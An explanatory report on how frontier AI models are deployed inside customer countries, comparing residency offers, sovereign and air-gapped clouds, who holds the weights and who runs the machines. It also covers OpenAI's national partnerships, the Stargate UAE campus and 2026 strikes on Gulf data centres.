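# Frontier AI Run Inside a Customer Country by Its Developer: Who Keeps What Control

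## What is an in-country deployment run by the developer?

In an in-country deployment, an AI model runs on computers inside a customer's country (the host country) while the company that trained it (the developer) or that company's cloud partner keeps control of it. Customers include governments, banks and energy companies. They mostly want frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. Very few countries produce such models, and almost all others rent them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite an index in which all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from the United States and China.

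### Weights and inference

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, a large cluster of computers adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski collected put the cost of a training programme for a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

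Inference is the use of the finished model. A computer loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and converts the user's text into numbers. The chips multiply those numbers by successive layers of weights to produce the next fragment of a word, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The weights must be in readable form somewhere inside the machine during this process, so a developer that moves inference to another country has to put a copy of them there.

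Anyone with a usable copy of the model can run it on suitable hardware without anything more from the developer. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, notes that a competitor with a stolen model could reuse it, retrain it for its own purposes or sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

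The developer also cannot recall a leaked copy of the model. It can take down a download link, change its passwords and sue the people it manages to identify, but it cannot delete the file from someone else's computer, and the model runs without contacting any outside server. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once a developer has released a model for public download, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. The same is true after a leak. The report also notes that a company serving a model from its own machines can fix a flaw for every user at once, while a company whose weights are in circulation cannot make anyone install the fix.

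### Why states want the machines at home and developers keep the weights

States want local machines for several reasons. TechTarget, a trade publication, lists the privacy of government and citizen data, better service in national languages, domestic jobs and the security of critical systems. It also names China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia among the countries whose laws keep certain data within their borders. Fear of a sudden cut-off became much more concrete in June 2026, when a US government directive led the American developer Anthropic to temporarily disable its two most advanced models worldwide. *Who controls intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Turkey's Daily Sabah, argues from that episode that public services and health care cannot rely solely on access that another country can end overnight.

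Developers refuse to transfer the weights because they would lose both the product and their control over it. A customer with the weights can remove the filters, monitoring and account rules that the developer uses to prevent misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that one person who does this can pass the altered copy to many others, and that the developer can no longer observe or trace how anyone uses the model. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, applies this to foreign armed forces, noting that American developers cannot tell when or how a country of concern uses weights that run on its own machines. Researchers are trying to build protection into the weights themselves, for example by erasing dangerous knowledge after training, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rates such methods as early-stage.

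### Five powers and three aims

"Sovereignty" is a loose word for what the host country wants. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a range that runs from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. The European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) scores cloud suppliers on 48 criteria under eight headings, and gives "data sovereignty" a lower grade than "technological autonomy" or "full sovereignty". For AI models, a coarser division into five powers is enough. Suppose a health ministry wants a frontier model to summarise patient records for hospital doctors. It might want any of these:

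- keeping data private, so that nobody outside its control can read the records or the summaries;
- operating the system, which means administering the machines, granting access and inspecting the logs;
- choosing and changing the model, whether by picking a different one, refusing an upgrade or retraining it on local medical vocabulary;
- keeping the service running if the supplier or the supplier's government withdraws (continuity, for short);
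- escaping foreign law, so that no foreign court or agency can compel whoever holds the records or runs the machines.

A ministry can gain more control over its data and still depend on the supplier to keep the system running. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reaches this conclusion about a December 2026 offer that puts Anthropic's Claude models in customers' own data centres. Customers get much stronger assurance about whether the supplier sees their data, but none that they could carry on if the supplier refused to continue or was not allowed to.

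A government has limited power over the model, even in programmes that developers design for governments. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) invites countries to adapt its models to local languages, laws and school curricula. In ChatGPT, however, local adaptation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. Under OpenAI's terms, the ministry could have summaries in its own language and medical style.

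The developer's "security" has three aims. It wants to keep the weights secret, for the reasons above. It also wants to prevent misuse. OpenAI's red lines for every deployment include helping with weapons of mass destruction, persecution and mass surveillance. A health ministry that uses the model to summarise records is unlikely to cross these lines, but an interior ministry using the same machines might. Finally, the developer wants to be able to stop the service if it discovers a flaw, the customer breaks the rules or its own government orders it to.

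Some of these wishes conflict. Monitoring for misuse usually requires a person or a program to examine the prompts, and the ministry's prompts contain patient records. The developer's ability to stop the service threatens the continuity of the ministry's work. Engineering cannot give both sides final control over the same shutdown switch, so their agreement has to specify who may use it and when.

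Keeping the customer's data private is largely compatible with keeping the developer's weights secret, because both face the same threat. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes how an administrator with full privileges on a machine can inspect its memory and extract the customer's text or the developer's weights. Confidential computing is a hardware protection meant to prevent this by keeping both encrypted while in use. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. The owner of a secret checks this statement before releasing the secret to the machine.

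### The range of arrangements

The six arrangements range from renting a model from abroad to having a copy of one. In all six, the ministry must follow its own country's health and privacy law, so the last column of the table covers only the companies and the machines.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the machines | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached over the internet from abroad | Developer or its cloud partner, abroad | Developer or cloud partner | Law of the supplier's home country and of the place where the machines stand |
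| Data residency | Developer or cloud partner, usually abroad | Developer or cloud partner | Host-country law for the stored files; the supplier's home law for the supplier |
| Inference residency | Developer or cloud partner, with a copy in the country or region | Developer or cloud partner | Local law for the machines; the supplier's home law for the supplier |
| Partner-operated cloud | Developer or cloud partner, with a copy on machines that a local firm runs | Local firm | Host-country law for the operator; foreign export law for the technology |
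| Isolated deployment | Developer or cloud partner keeps the rights and protects a copy on the host's site | Usually cleared local staff | Host-country law on site; the supplier's home law for new versions |
| Downloaded model | The state | The state or its contractor | Host-country law and the model's licence |

When a ministry uses a model over the internet, hospital software sends each record to a server abroad and gets back a summary. The ministry never receives the weights, and the company running the model may not be its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two services, one where Amazon's cloud division AWS runs inference for Claude and one where Anthropic does. A ministry that wants to know who can read its records therefore has to ask which service it bought, as well as which model.

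With data residency, a provider commits to storing data in a particular region. OpenAI offers this in ten regions for saved conversations, uploaded files and their backups, according to *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. A record can still be sent abroad for processing and then returned. That may satisfy a law about where hospitals store their files, but it would violate one that also requires processing to stay in the country.

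Inference residency adds a promise about the computation. OpenAI guarantees that GPU work on customer content stays in the region, but other processing may still take place elsewhere. OpenAI's examples include routing requests and extracting text from uploaded PDF or Word files. If the ministry's records are PDFs, their full text could cross the border before any GPU in the region starts on the summary. The region may also be larger than the country. OpenAI's European region covers the whole European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a Portuguese ministry's inference could run in another state, which is not an in-country deployment in the strict sense. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) records that the company extended the option in January 2026 to eligible customers of its health-care product in the United States and Europe. In the United Arab Emirates,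 the third region on the list, customers get only one model, GPT-5.2.

A supplier can also install its machines in the customer's building. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced this arrangement for Claude, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are to be offered the same way. The customer supplies floor space, power and cooling. Amazon installs and runs the chips, either for one customer or for a group that the customer picks. Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) says this group could be the public bodies in a national AI programme. Amazon says its new isolation hardware prevents both Amazon and Anthropic from accessing customers' data. According to UA.News' *AWS to enable Claude in customer data centers*,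 Amazon also says this hardware was one reason Anthropic agreed to the idea. Cornelißen found no independent test of the protection. This is a connected deployment, which means it keeps a network link to its supplier. The ministry could keep its records in its own building, but an American company would still run the machines there.

In a partner-operated cloud, a local firm runs the cloud on a foreign company's technology and controls who may administer it. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe this as a jurisdictional shield. If the American company receives an order for data, such as one under the US CLOUD Act, it is not supposed to hold the records, and the firm that does is supposed to answer only to another country's courts. Their institute at Stanford has received money from several of the companies in the survey,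 though the brief is not flattering to them. The health ministry gets a supplier that its own courts can reach, but the developer has another company to worry about, since its weights now run on machines that neither it nor its usual cloud partner administers. The local firm still depends on its foreign partner for new versions of the software.

An isolated, or air-gapped, deployment has no link to the supplier or the internet. Meinhardt and colleagues find that its main users are in defence, national security and critical infrastructure, with cleared local staff in charge. No one abroad can switch off such a system over a network, so it offers the strongest continuity of the developer-controlled arrangements. The developer also sees least in this arrangement. It cannot watch for misuse as it happens or repair a flaw remotely, and each new version has to be carried in by hand. After a cut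 cable or a diplomatic quarrel, the ministry could keep producing its summaries for a while, but on a model that gets older every month. Meinhardt and colleagues also doubt that every product sold as air-gapped really is, and think many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a remote shutdown.

The last arrangement removes the developer's control. The ministry downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own computers or a contractor's. Even companies that keep their best models private publish the weights of other models, and OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* says governments can run its open-weight models on their own infrastructure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical line here because a developer can tighten, change or end every earlier arrangement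 but cannot undo this one.

For the ministry, the same fact guarantees that no one can take away a copy it already has. But it needs the hardware to run that copy. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) for Kimi K3, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national inference capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They advise states to store the weights locally, since a hosting service can close as easily as any other channel and the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open models in July 2026. The ministry would also give up some capability. In a joint British and American test of hacking skill that July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The ministry could find out how much of that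 gap would show up in summaries of patient records by trying both Kimi K3 and an American model.

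## What do cloud companies sell as sovereign or air-gapped AI?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the largest set of products that fall between renting a model from abroad and downloading one. They call these products "sovereign" clouds, a label that covers both services the supplier runs entirely by itself and machines that never connect to the internet.

### Three tiers

Meinhardt and colleagues sort these products into three tiers, according to who operates the cloud and whether it connects to the supplier.

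In the first tier, the supplier owns and runs the cloud but technically limits its own access to the customer's data. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time, which makes the stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This would protect a health ministry's stored records well, but it does less while a model is summarising them, because the model needs readable text. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the added controls do not free the companies from American jurisdiction.

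The second tier is partner-operated clouds, which local firms run on American technology. Microsoft and Google have many such partners, in Europe and elsewhere. The third tier is disconnected clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues place Google Distributed Cloud, Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud and Amazon's Top Secret Regions in this tier. The Google and Microsoft products also come in connected versions, so a ministry cannot tell from the product name alone whether it is buying an isolated system.

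The products also differ sharply in which AI models they run, which the classification does not cover. Anyone can install an open-weight model, but a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, can run in a sovereign cloud only if the developer agrees to put a copy there.

### Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is Google's cloud software for sites outside its own data centres. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. In the connected version, the customer provides the servers and Google manages the software on them. In the air-gapped version, Google supplies purpose-built hardware and the system works without a connection to Google.

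Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how Google supplies the hardware. Google surveys the site's space, power and cooling and designs the system, and a hardware manufacturer then delivers the finished racks. Installations range from three racks to hundreds, according to Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. Administrators reach the machines over a management network that is physically separate from the one carrying the customer's work. The racks also connect to the customer's own networks, and the software has settings for how programs inside may reach other networks or the internet. A ministry that wants isolation therefore has to configure the system that way and check that it stays isolated.

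Someone with internet access downloads new software from Google, copies it to a hard drive or thumb drive, carries the drive into the site and uploads the files there. The operators then compute a checksum, a short value derived from every byte of a file, and compare it with the value Google supplies. If the two differ, the file changed on the way. Google accepts two methods, SHA256 and MD5. SHA256 is safer because researchers have long been able to construct two different files with the same MD5 value. The ministry cannot use either method to detect a flaw or an unwelcome change in Google's new version, since a file that arrives exactly as Google released it passes the test.

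Google, a partner company or both together can operate the air-gapped version, and the customer can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearances, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Administrator access has several levels. Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes three groups of staff:

- Infrastructure operators set up the hardware, install updates, watch the security logs and respond to incidents.
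- Platform administrators create user accounts and decide who may use which resources.
- Application operators build and run the programs that the customer's employees use.

Google notes that organisations divide these tasks in different ways. The health ministry could give the second and third roles to its own IT department and leave the first to Google or a contractor. The ministry would then decide which doctors can use the summarising tool, but Google or the contractor would control the underlying machines. The choice of infrastructure operator matters most for sovereignty because the operator has the deepest access and the system cannot be updated without it.

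Google's air-gapped system also calculates charges on site, and the usage figures do not appear in Google's online console, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*.

### Gemini on isolated machines

Google is unusual in offering its own closed frontier models, the Gemini family, for isolated sites. Shirodkar (2025) announced the plan in April 2025. Google later made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version and in preview for connected customers (SC Media, *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*). In April 2026 Sambi announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models for connected customers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Customers of both versions can also run open-weight models. Google's AI gateway sends each request to a suitable model and logs every call. On an isolated site the log stays with the operators, so looking for misuse would fall to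 them.

Google sends copies of its model weights to machines that it may not operate and cannot contact, and relies on hardware encryption to keep them secret. Nvidia described this protection in May 2026, when Gemini 3.0 became available in preview on a Dell server with Nvidia's confidential computing.

Three racks are a large purchase for a single ministry, but Google's partners now sell a smaller system. Cirrascale (2026), an American company that rents out AI computing, began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud in April 2026, in connected and fully air-gapped versions. According to *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the system is one Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia chips. Eight Nvidia Blackwell chips hold roughly 1.4 to 2.3 terabytes in their fast memory, depending on the version. Kimi K3 would not fit at one byte per weight, so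 the Gemini model on this server must be smaller or more heavily compressed.

Cirrascale uses "on-premises" loosely in its marketing. On the same page, it tells customers that the model runs inside their own environment and that it runs inside Cirrascale's infrastructure. According to the 2026 announcement, the machines are in Cirrascale's data centres. A foreign ministry would get a private system, shared with no other customers, but the deployment would be in-country only if the server were in the ministry's own country.

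Other developers can use the same technique. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, also plans to bring its latest models to customers' sites on Dell machines with Nvidia's confidential computing, according to Techedt's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents*.

### Governments that use Google's version

SC Media lists three Singaporean agencies among the early users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, which works for the defence ministry; GovTech, the government technology agency; and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI is another early user.

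The German armed forces have ordered two air-gapped clouds from Google, according to Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr*. BWI, the forces' IT company, will install them in the military's own data centres, and each can take over if the other fails. They are due to be working by the end of 2027. Local staff will manage and maintain them, and Google will have no access. The forces chose Google partly because the SAP software they use for logistics and administration needs a particular kind of platform.

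Germany's three federal intelligence services plan a shared system on the same Google product, according to an investigation by the broadcasters NDR and WDR, summarised in mobiFlip's *Deutsche Geheimdienste setzen offenbar auf Google*. The services would use the system, which they call the ND-Cloud, to exchange documents classified up to "secret", a laborious task they now do on specially shielded computers. Insiders put the cost at 500 million euros or more. The services had apparently hoped to start in the first quarter of 2027, but several components still need approval from the federal office for information security, and the money will follow only after that.

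The security expert Sven Herpig points out that the software updates would still come from Google, and says it is unclear how the German side would check their effects or when an update would require a new security approval. Verifying a checksum would not settle either question. According to UA.News' *German intelligence services plan isolated Google cloud*, the domestic intelligence service defended the choice by saying that European products remain its priority but that its ability to act depends on having the most modern technology available. The critics are mainly concerned about dependence on Google, while the agency's defence is mainly about capability, so both can be right.

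Press accounts of the two German projects cover data storage, data exchange and SAP software, but do not mention Gemini. A government that orders an air-gapped cloud can run a frontier model on it later, but the order alone does not mean it will.

In Malaysia, the local company DNeX operates air-gapped systems that use Google's technology. In India, the telecoms company Bharti Airtel sells an air-gapped cloud on Google's platform to defence and government customers, and Airtel staff run it on the customer's site, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*. Airtel also lists a portable version for use in the field. Advertised uses include translating documents, transcribing audio, detecting faces in video and analysing call records. A border unit could use these tools on a captured phone or a government could use them to follow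 its critics, and Google cannot see which is happening because the system is not connected to it.

In July 2026 Google offered two tiers of service in India on the same day. The first was Gemini inside Indian organisations' own data centres, with supporting services that need no public internet connection, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). The second was Gemini 3.5 Flash on Google's ordinary online platform, with a commitment to process requests in India. The second tier is inference residency, and Google runs the service.

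### Microsoft's private cloud

Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud runs on machines the customer controls. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) describes its three parts. Azure Local runs the servers and storage, Microsoft 365 Local provides e-mail and document sharing, and Foundry Local runs AI models. Microsoft (2026) says an installation can be a single machine or a cluster of thousands.

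The connected and disconnected versions differ mainly in where they run the control plane, the software administrators use to set up, change and shut down services. The connected version runs it in one of Microsoft's cloud regions, while the disconnected version runs it on the customer's site. If a cable failed or Microsoft withdrew, a ministry with the disconnected version could still manage its system, though it would need Microsoft for new software. The ministry's staff, or a contractor it chose, would hold administrator access. In Luxembourg, the telecoms company Proximus plans to offer the disconnected version to its customers.

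Microsoft made the disconnected versions of Azure Local and Microsoft 365 Local available worldwide in February 2026, but offered large AI models only to "qualified customers". ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that Microsoft extended Foundry Local, which had previously run small models on laptops, desktops and other devices, to racks of AMD and Nvidia chips. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes the service for large installations as a preview. Customers have to apply for access, and Microsoft reviews each request.

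Phillips does not name any of the large models. Customers can take models from Microsoft's catalogue or their own collection, and a ministry can add a model to its own collection only if it already has the weights. For the version that runs on individual devices, Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local* names models from the GPT OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi families, which are known mainly for their open-weight releases. Microsoft's example for the larger version uses Phi-4-mini, one of the company's small open-weight models. A camera system on a metal-cutting line identifies a surface defect, and the model writes a plain-language guess at the cause for the machine's operator.

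Microsoft also advertises an "OpenAI-compatible" interface, meaning that programs can send it requests in the same format that OpenAI's service uses. The term does not imply that OpenAI's closed models run on the customer's machines.

The documented models for Microsoft's isolated product are open-weight, and Microsoft has published no promise to offer a closed frontier model on it. The ministry can keep its copy, as with any downloaded model, but has to do without the strongest closed models. It pays Microsoft for support and the software around the model.

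### Amazon's three products

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Only staff who live in the European Union operate it, and Amazon plans to require EU citizenship as well. Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of the partner-operated clouds because Amazon, an American company, still owns it.

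Amazon also builds isolated clouds for intelligence work. It calls the American ones Top Secret Regions, and British intelligence agencies use similar Amazon infrastructure. Much about these systems is classified, apparently including which AI models they run.

The third product is the December 2026 offer of Claude in customers' own data centres. Unlike with Google's air-gapped version, the ministry cannot run the system itself, and Anthropic and Amazon keep a connection through which they can update or stop it.

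### Clouds that local firms run

S3NS and Bleu are the main French examples of the second tier. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the defence and technology group Thales, uses Google's technology. Bleu, which the telecoms company Orange and the IT services firm Capgemini own jointly, uses Microsoft's. Both designed their services around SecNumCloud, France's highest standard for cloud security, which requires data to remain under European law. In Germany, the SAP subsidiary Delos has a similar role, providing Microsoft's technology for public administration. In each case the local firm controls administrator access, and the American company provides the software.

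Thales is repeating the model in Germany. In May 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced a new cloud that a German company, wholly owned by Thales and managed by local staff, will run on dedicated infrastructure. The service opened in preview, with general availability planned for the end of 2026. According to TelecomTV's *DT, Thales add fuel to Germany’s sovereign services fire*, the German operation will be technically identical to S3NS. Customers will be able to use the French and German sites as backups for each other. This helps if one site has a fire or a power failure, but it helps less if Google stops supplying updates, because both sites would lose them at the same time.

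German public bodies also have a domestic alternative. Deutsche Telekom and SAP won a federal contract for a shared AI platform after Google and the German IT company Adesso withdrew their complaints about the procurement. One of its first applications will be KIPITZ, an assistant that summarises and translates documents for public employees. It will run on Deutsche Telekom's own infrastructure. This removes the American cloud company, but the government would still depend on a foreign developer if it used a foreign model.

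It is unconfirmed whether S3NS, Bleu, Delos, the new Thales cloud or Amazon's European cloud run closed frontier models. The American partner's catalogue is a poor guide to what the partner-operated clouds offer, because running a closed model there means placing its weights on machines that another company administers. Google has accepted that for its air-gapped product, which partners can operate, so it might accept it for S3NS too. Microsoft would also need permission from OpenAI or another developer for any closed model it did not build. A ministry that needs a particular model should ask the operator for a written list of available models.

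### The products compared

| Product | Operator | Network link to the supplier | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Customer provides the hardware; Google manages the software | Yes | Closed (Gemini Flash, in preview) or open-weight |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Google, a partner or both | None; staff carry updates in on a drive | Closed (Gemini) or open-weight |
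| Gemini through Cirrascale | Cirrascale, in its own data centres | Customer's choice | Closed (Gemini) |
| Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Customer or its contractor | Customer's choice | Open-weight in Microsoft's published examples |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German subsidiaries, with staff resident in the EU | Separate from Amazon's global cloud | Unconfirmed |
| Claude in the customer's data centre | Amazon | Yes | Closed (Claude) |
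| S3NS (France) | S3NS, under Thales's majority ownership | Google supplies the software | Unconfirmed |
| Bleu (France) | Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft supplies the software | Unconfirmed |
| Delos (Germany) | Delos, a subsidiary of SAP | Microsoft supplies the software | Unconfirmed |
| Thales cloud in Germany (in preview) | New German company that Thales owns | Google supplies the software | Unconfirmed |

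## What have national partnership programmes promised and delivered?

Any qualifying customer can buy the cloud products described so far. OpenAI also makes separate deals with governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, each with its own mix of data centres, software and investment. The earliest deals date from 2025, so there is now a record to compare with the announcements.

### What OpenAI offers and what it asks for

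OpenAI (2025) launched the programme on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced that January with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Under the programme, OpenAI helps partner countries build data centres on their own soil and gives their citizens a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It also promises to keep improving the security of its models and the buildings that house them, and to invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors. In return, partner countries invest in expanding Stargate, which OpenAI presents as a contribution to continued American leadership in AI. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with countries or regions.

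Partners do not receive the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI argues most countries cannot realistically have their own frontier model and should aim for access that suits their needs. OpenAI can adapt the model to local languages and, in some cases, to a partner's own data, but the partner cannot inspect the model or retrain it independently. Some partners contribute something other than money. Iceland, for example, gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic data in a partnership meant to help preserve the language.

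OpenAI also coordinates its partnerships with the American government and describes them as a way to spread "democratic AI", as opposed to authoritarian versions that governments would use to consolidate power. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that a country that can get frontier AI only through OpenAI could become tied to American interests with no practical way out. They also note that the American democracy organisation Freedom House rates the first major partner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), "not free". OpenAI responds that working with undemocratic governments can help them become more liberal. That may be true in some cases, but the UAE's capital, land and energy are a simpler explanation for why OpenAI chose it first.

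By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had found public information on 18 initiatives under way. About half involved Stargate data centres, six were purely educational, and one, in Australia, involved an investment in computing outside Stargate. So OpenAI passed its target of ten in a little over a year, even without the education schemes. For sovereignty, the kind of initiative matters more than the number. An education scheme doesn't require any part of a model to run in the country, whereas a data-centre project at least creates a place to run one. The 18 are announcements at very different stages, and OpenAI has since backed away from some of them.

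### The plan for Abu Dhabi

The UAE has gone furthest. When US President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments unveiled plans for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of current demand. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the site as the largest such deployment outside the United States. A consortium led by the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus with American partners, under a new technology agreement between the two governments.

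A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that OpenAI's part of the campus would be a one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. The partners were G42, Oracle, SoftBank, the chip designer Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites, and Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that it would match every dollar it spent on the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for AI infrastructure in the United States. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. This was a large concession for a country that wanted more control over its AI, because it gave up ties with one of the two countries that produce leading models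 before it had received a working data centre.

OpenAI wrote only that the UAE would "enable ChatGPT nationwide", and people there could already use ChatGPT. Axios reported that the entire population would get ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, but Gulf News' *Is ChatGPT Plus free in the UAE?* later explained that OpenAI's phrase meant access, with no confirmed free subscriptions.

The cluster is far larger than the country's own government could need. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres, puts the first 200 megawatts at the equivalent of about 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of 7.6 billion dollars. Analysts use the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, as a unit of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national inference capacity serving government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to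 low hundreds of millions of dollars, so the first fifth of the cluster alone would cost dozens of times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt would provide about two million H100 equivalents and cost 37.9 billion dollars, while Reuters gives a figure of 30 billion.

Most of that capacity would therefore serve other customers. OpenAI wrote of providing computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, which holds up to half the world's population. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, which would make the UAE mainly a landlord and investor. Ownership would give the UAE some bargaining power, since OpenAI would need G42's agreement to keep using the machines. But if OpenAI left, G42 would have the chips without an OpenAI frontier model to run on them. It could look for another tenant or run open-weight models, as far as its American chip licences allowed.

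### Is the first phase running?

By early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts were in operation. In early September, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Khazna, the G42-backed company building the campus, was still promising them for the fourth quarter. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the phase as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state AI company as claiming that work had never stopped.

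Epoch AI's entry, updated on 23 November, still listed the site as under construction with no power in use. Epoch AI projected that two buildings would be operational on 1 December. The projection is uncertain because its latest satellite image dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete. The analysts estimated progress since then by comparing the site with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman building had fallen more than a year behind schedule and was due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster, so the analysts expected both sites to open at about the same time. The image also predates the war that began in the region in February 2026.

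Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, and it had seen no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings. Even that date assumes that eight more buildings would start soon after the image was taken, at most a few months apart.

### The service that did start

OpenAI delivered a much smaller promise first when it began to offer inference residency in the UAE in August 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. The UAE had been a data-residency region since November 2025. Early users of that service included G42, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala and several universities.

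When the service opened, Khazna was still promising the campus's first 200 megawatts for later that year, so the service must have started on other machines in the country. OpenAI names the country in its help pages but not the data centre. Serving some companies, universities and public bodies takes a small share of a gigawatt, and evidently could begin before a gigawatt was built. A government that wants local inference for its own offices may therefore not need to finance a giant campus first.

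The service covers only ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities. It launched with only GPT-5.2, and by late November OpenAI had moved it to the newer GPT-5.6 family. Its customers still lacked several features, including workspace agents, which carry out tasks on an organisation's behalf.

As in OpenAI's other regions, the guarantee covers only the GPU work. Text extraction from PDF files, request routing, user logins and usage analysis may still take place abroad, and OpenAI may also store billing information and workspace details, such as names and settings, outside the country. Third-party services, including web search, apply their own terms to whatever the customer sends them.

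An Emirati hospital group can narrow these gaps itself. If ChatGPT searches the web for a drug interaction, the query goes to an outside company, so the group may want to switch web search off. It can also extract the text of patients' letters on its own computers before uploading, but staff will know to do this only if they have read the help page closely. OpenAI advises customers that need stricter controls to ask about broader residency options, and says its plans for these are still in development.

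The inference residency OpenAI offers also depends on the sales channel. An Emirati company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI can keep its inference in the UAE. If it buys through Amazon's online marketplace, it can store its data in the UAE, but OpenAI offers it inference residency only in the United States.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Inference residency makes the computation depend on the host country for physical protection, which in the Gulf in 2026 has included protection from missiles. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026), drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment, and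 in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Iran struck again in July, saying it had hit Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles. Fattah and colleagues report that satellite images showed damage to two data centres there. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the country's supreme leader, called the target a major information-processing asset of the enemy. Amazon advised customers to avoid the affected parts of its network. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

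Iran also threatened to strike OpenAI's Stargate campus if the United States went ahead with attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web (2026). On 3 April a senior Revolutionary Guards officer released a video that showed the site first in a blurred satellite view and then in sharp night-vision footage. A few days earlier the Guards had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

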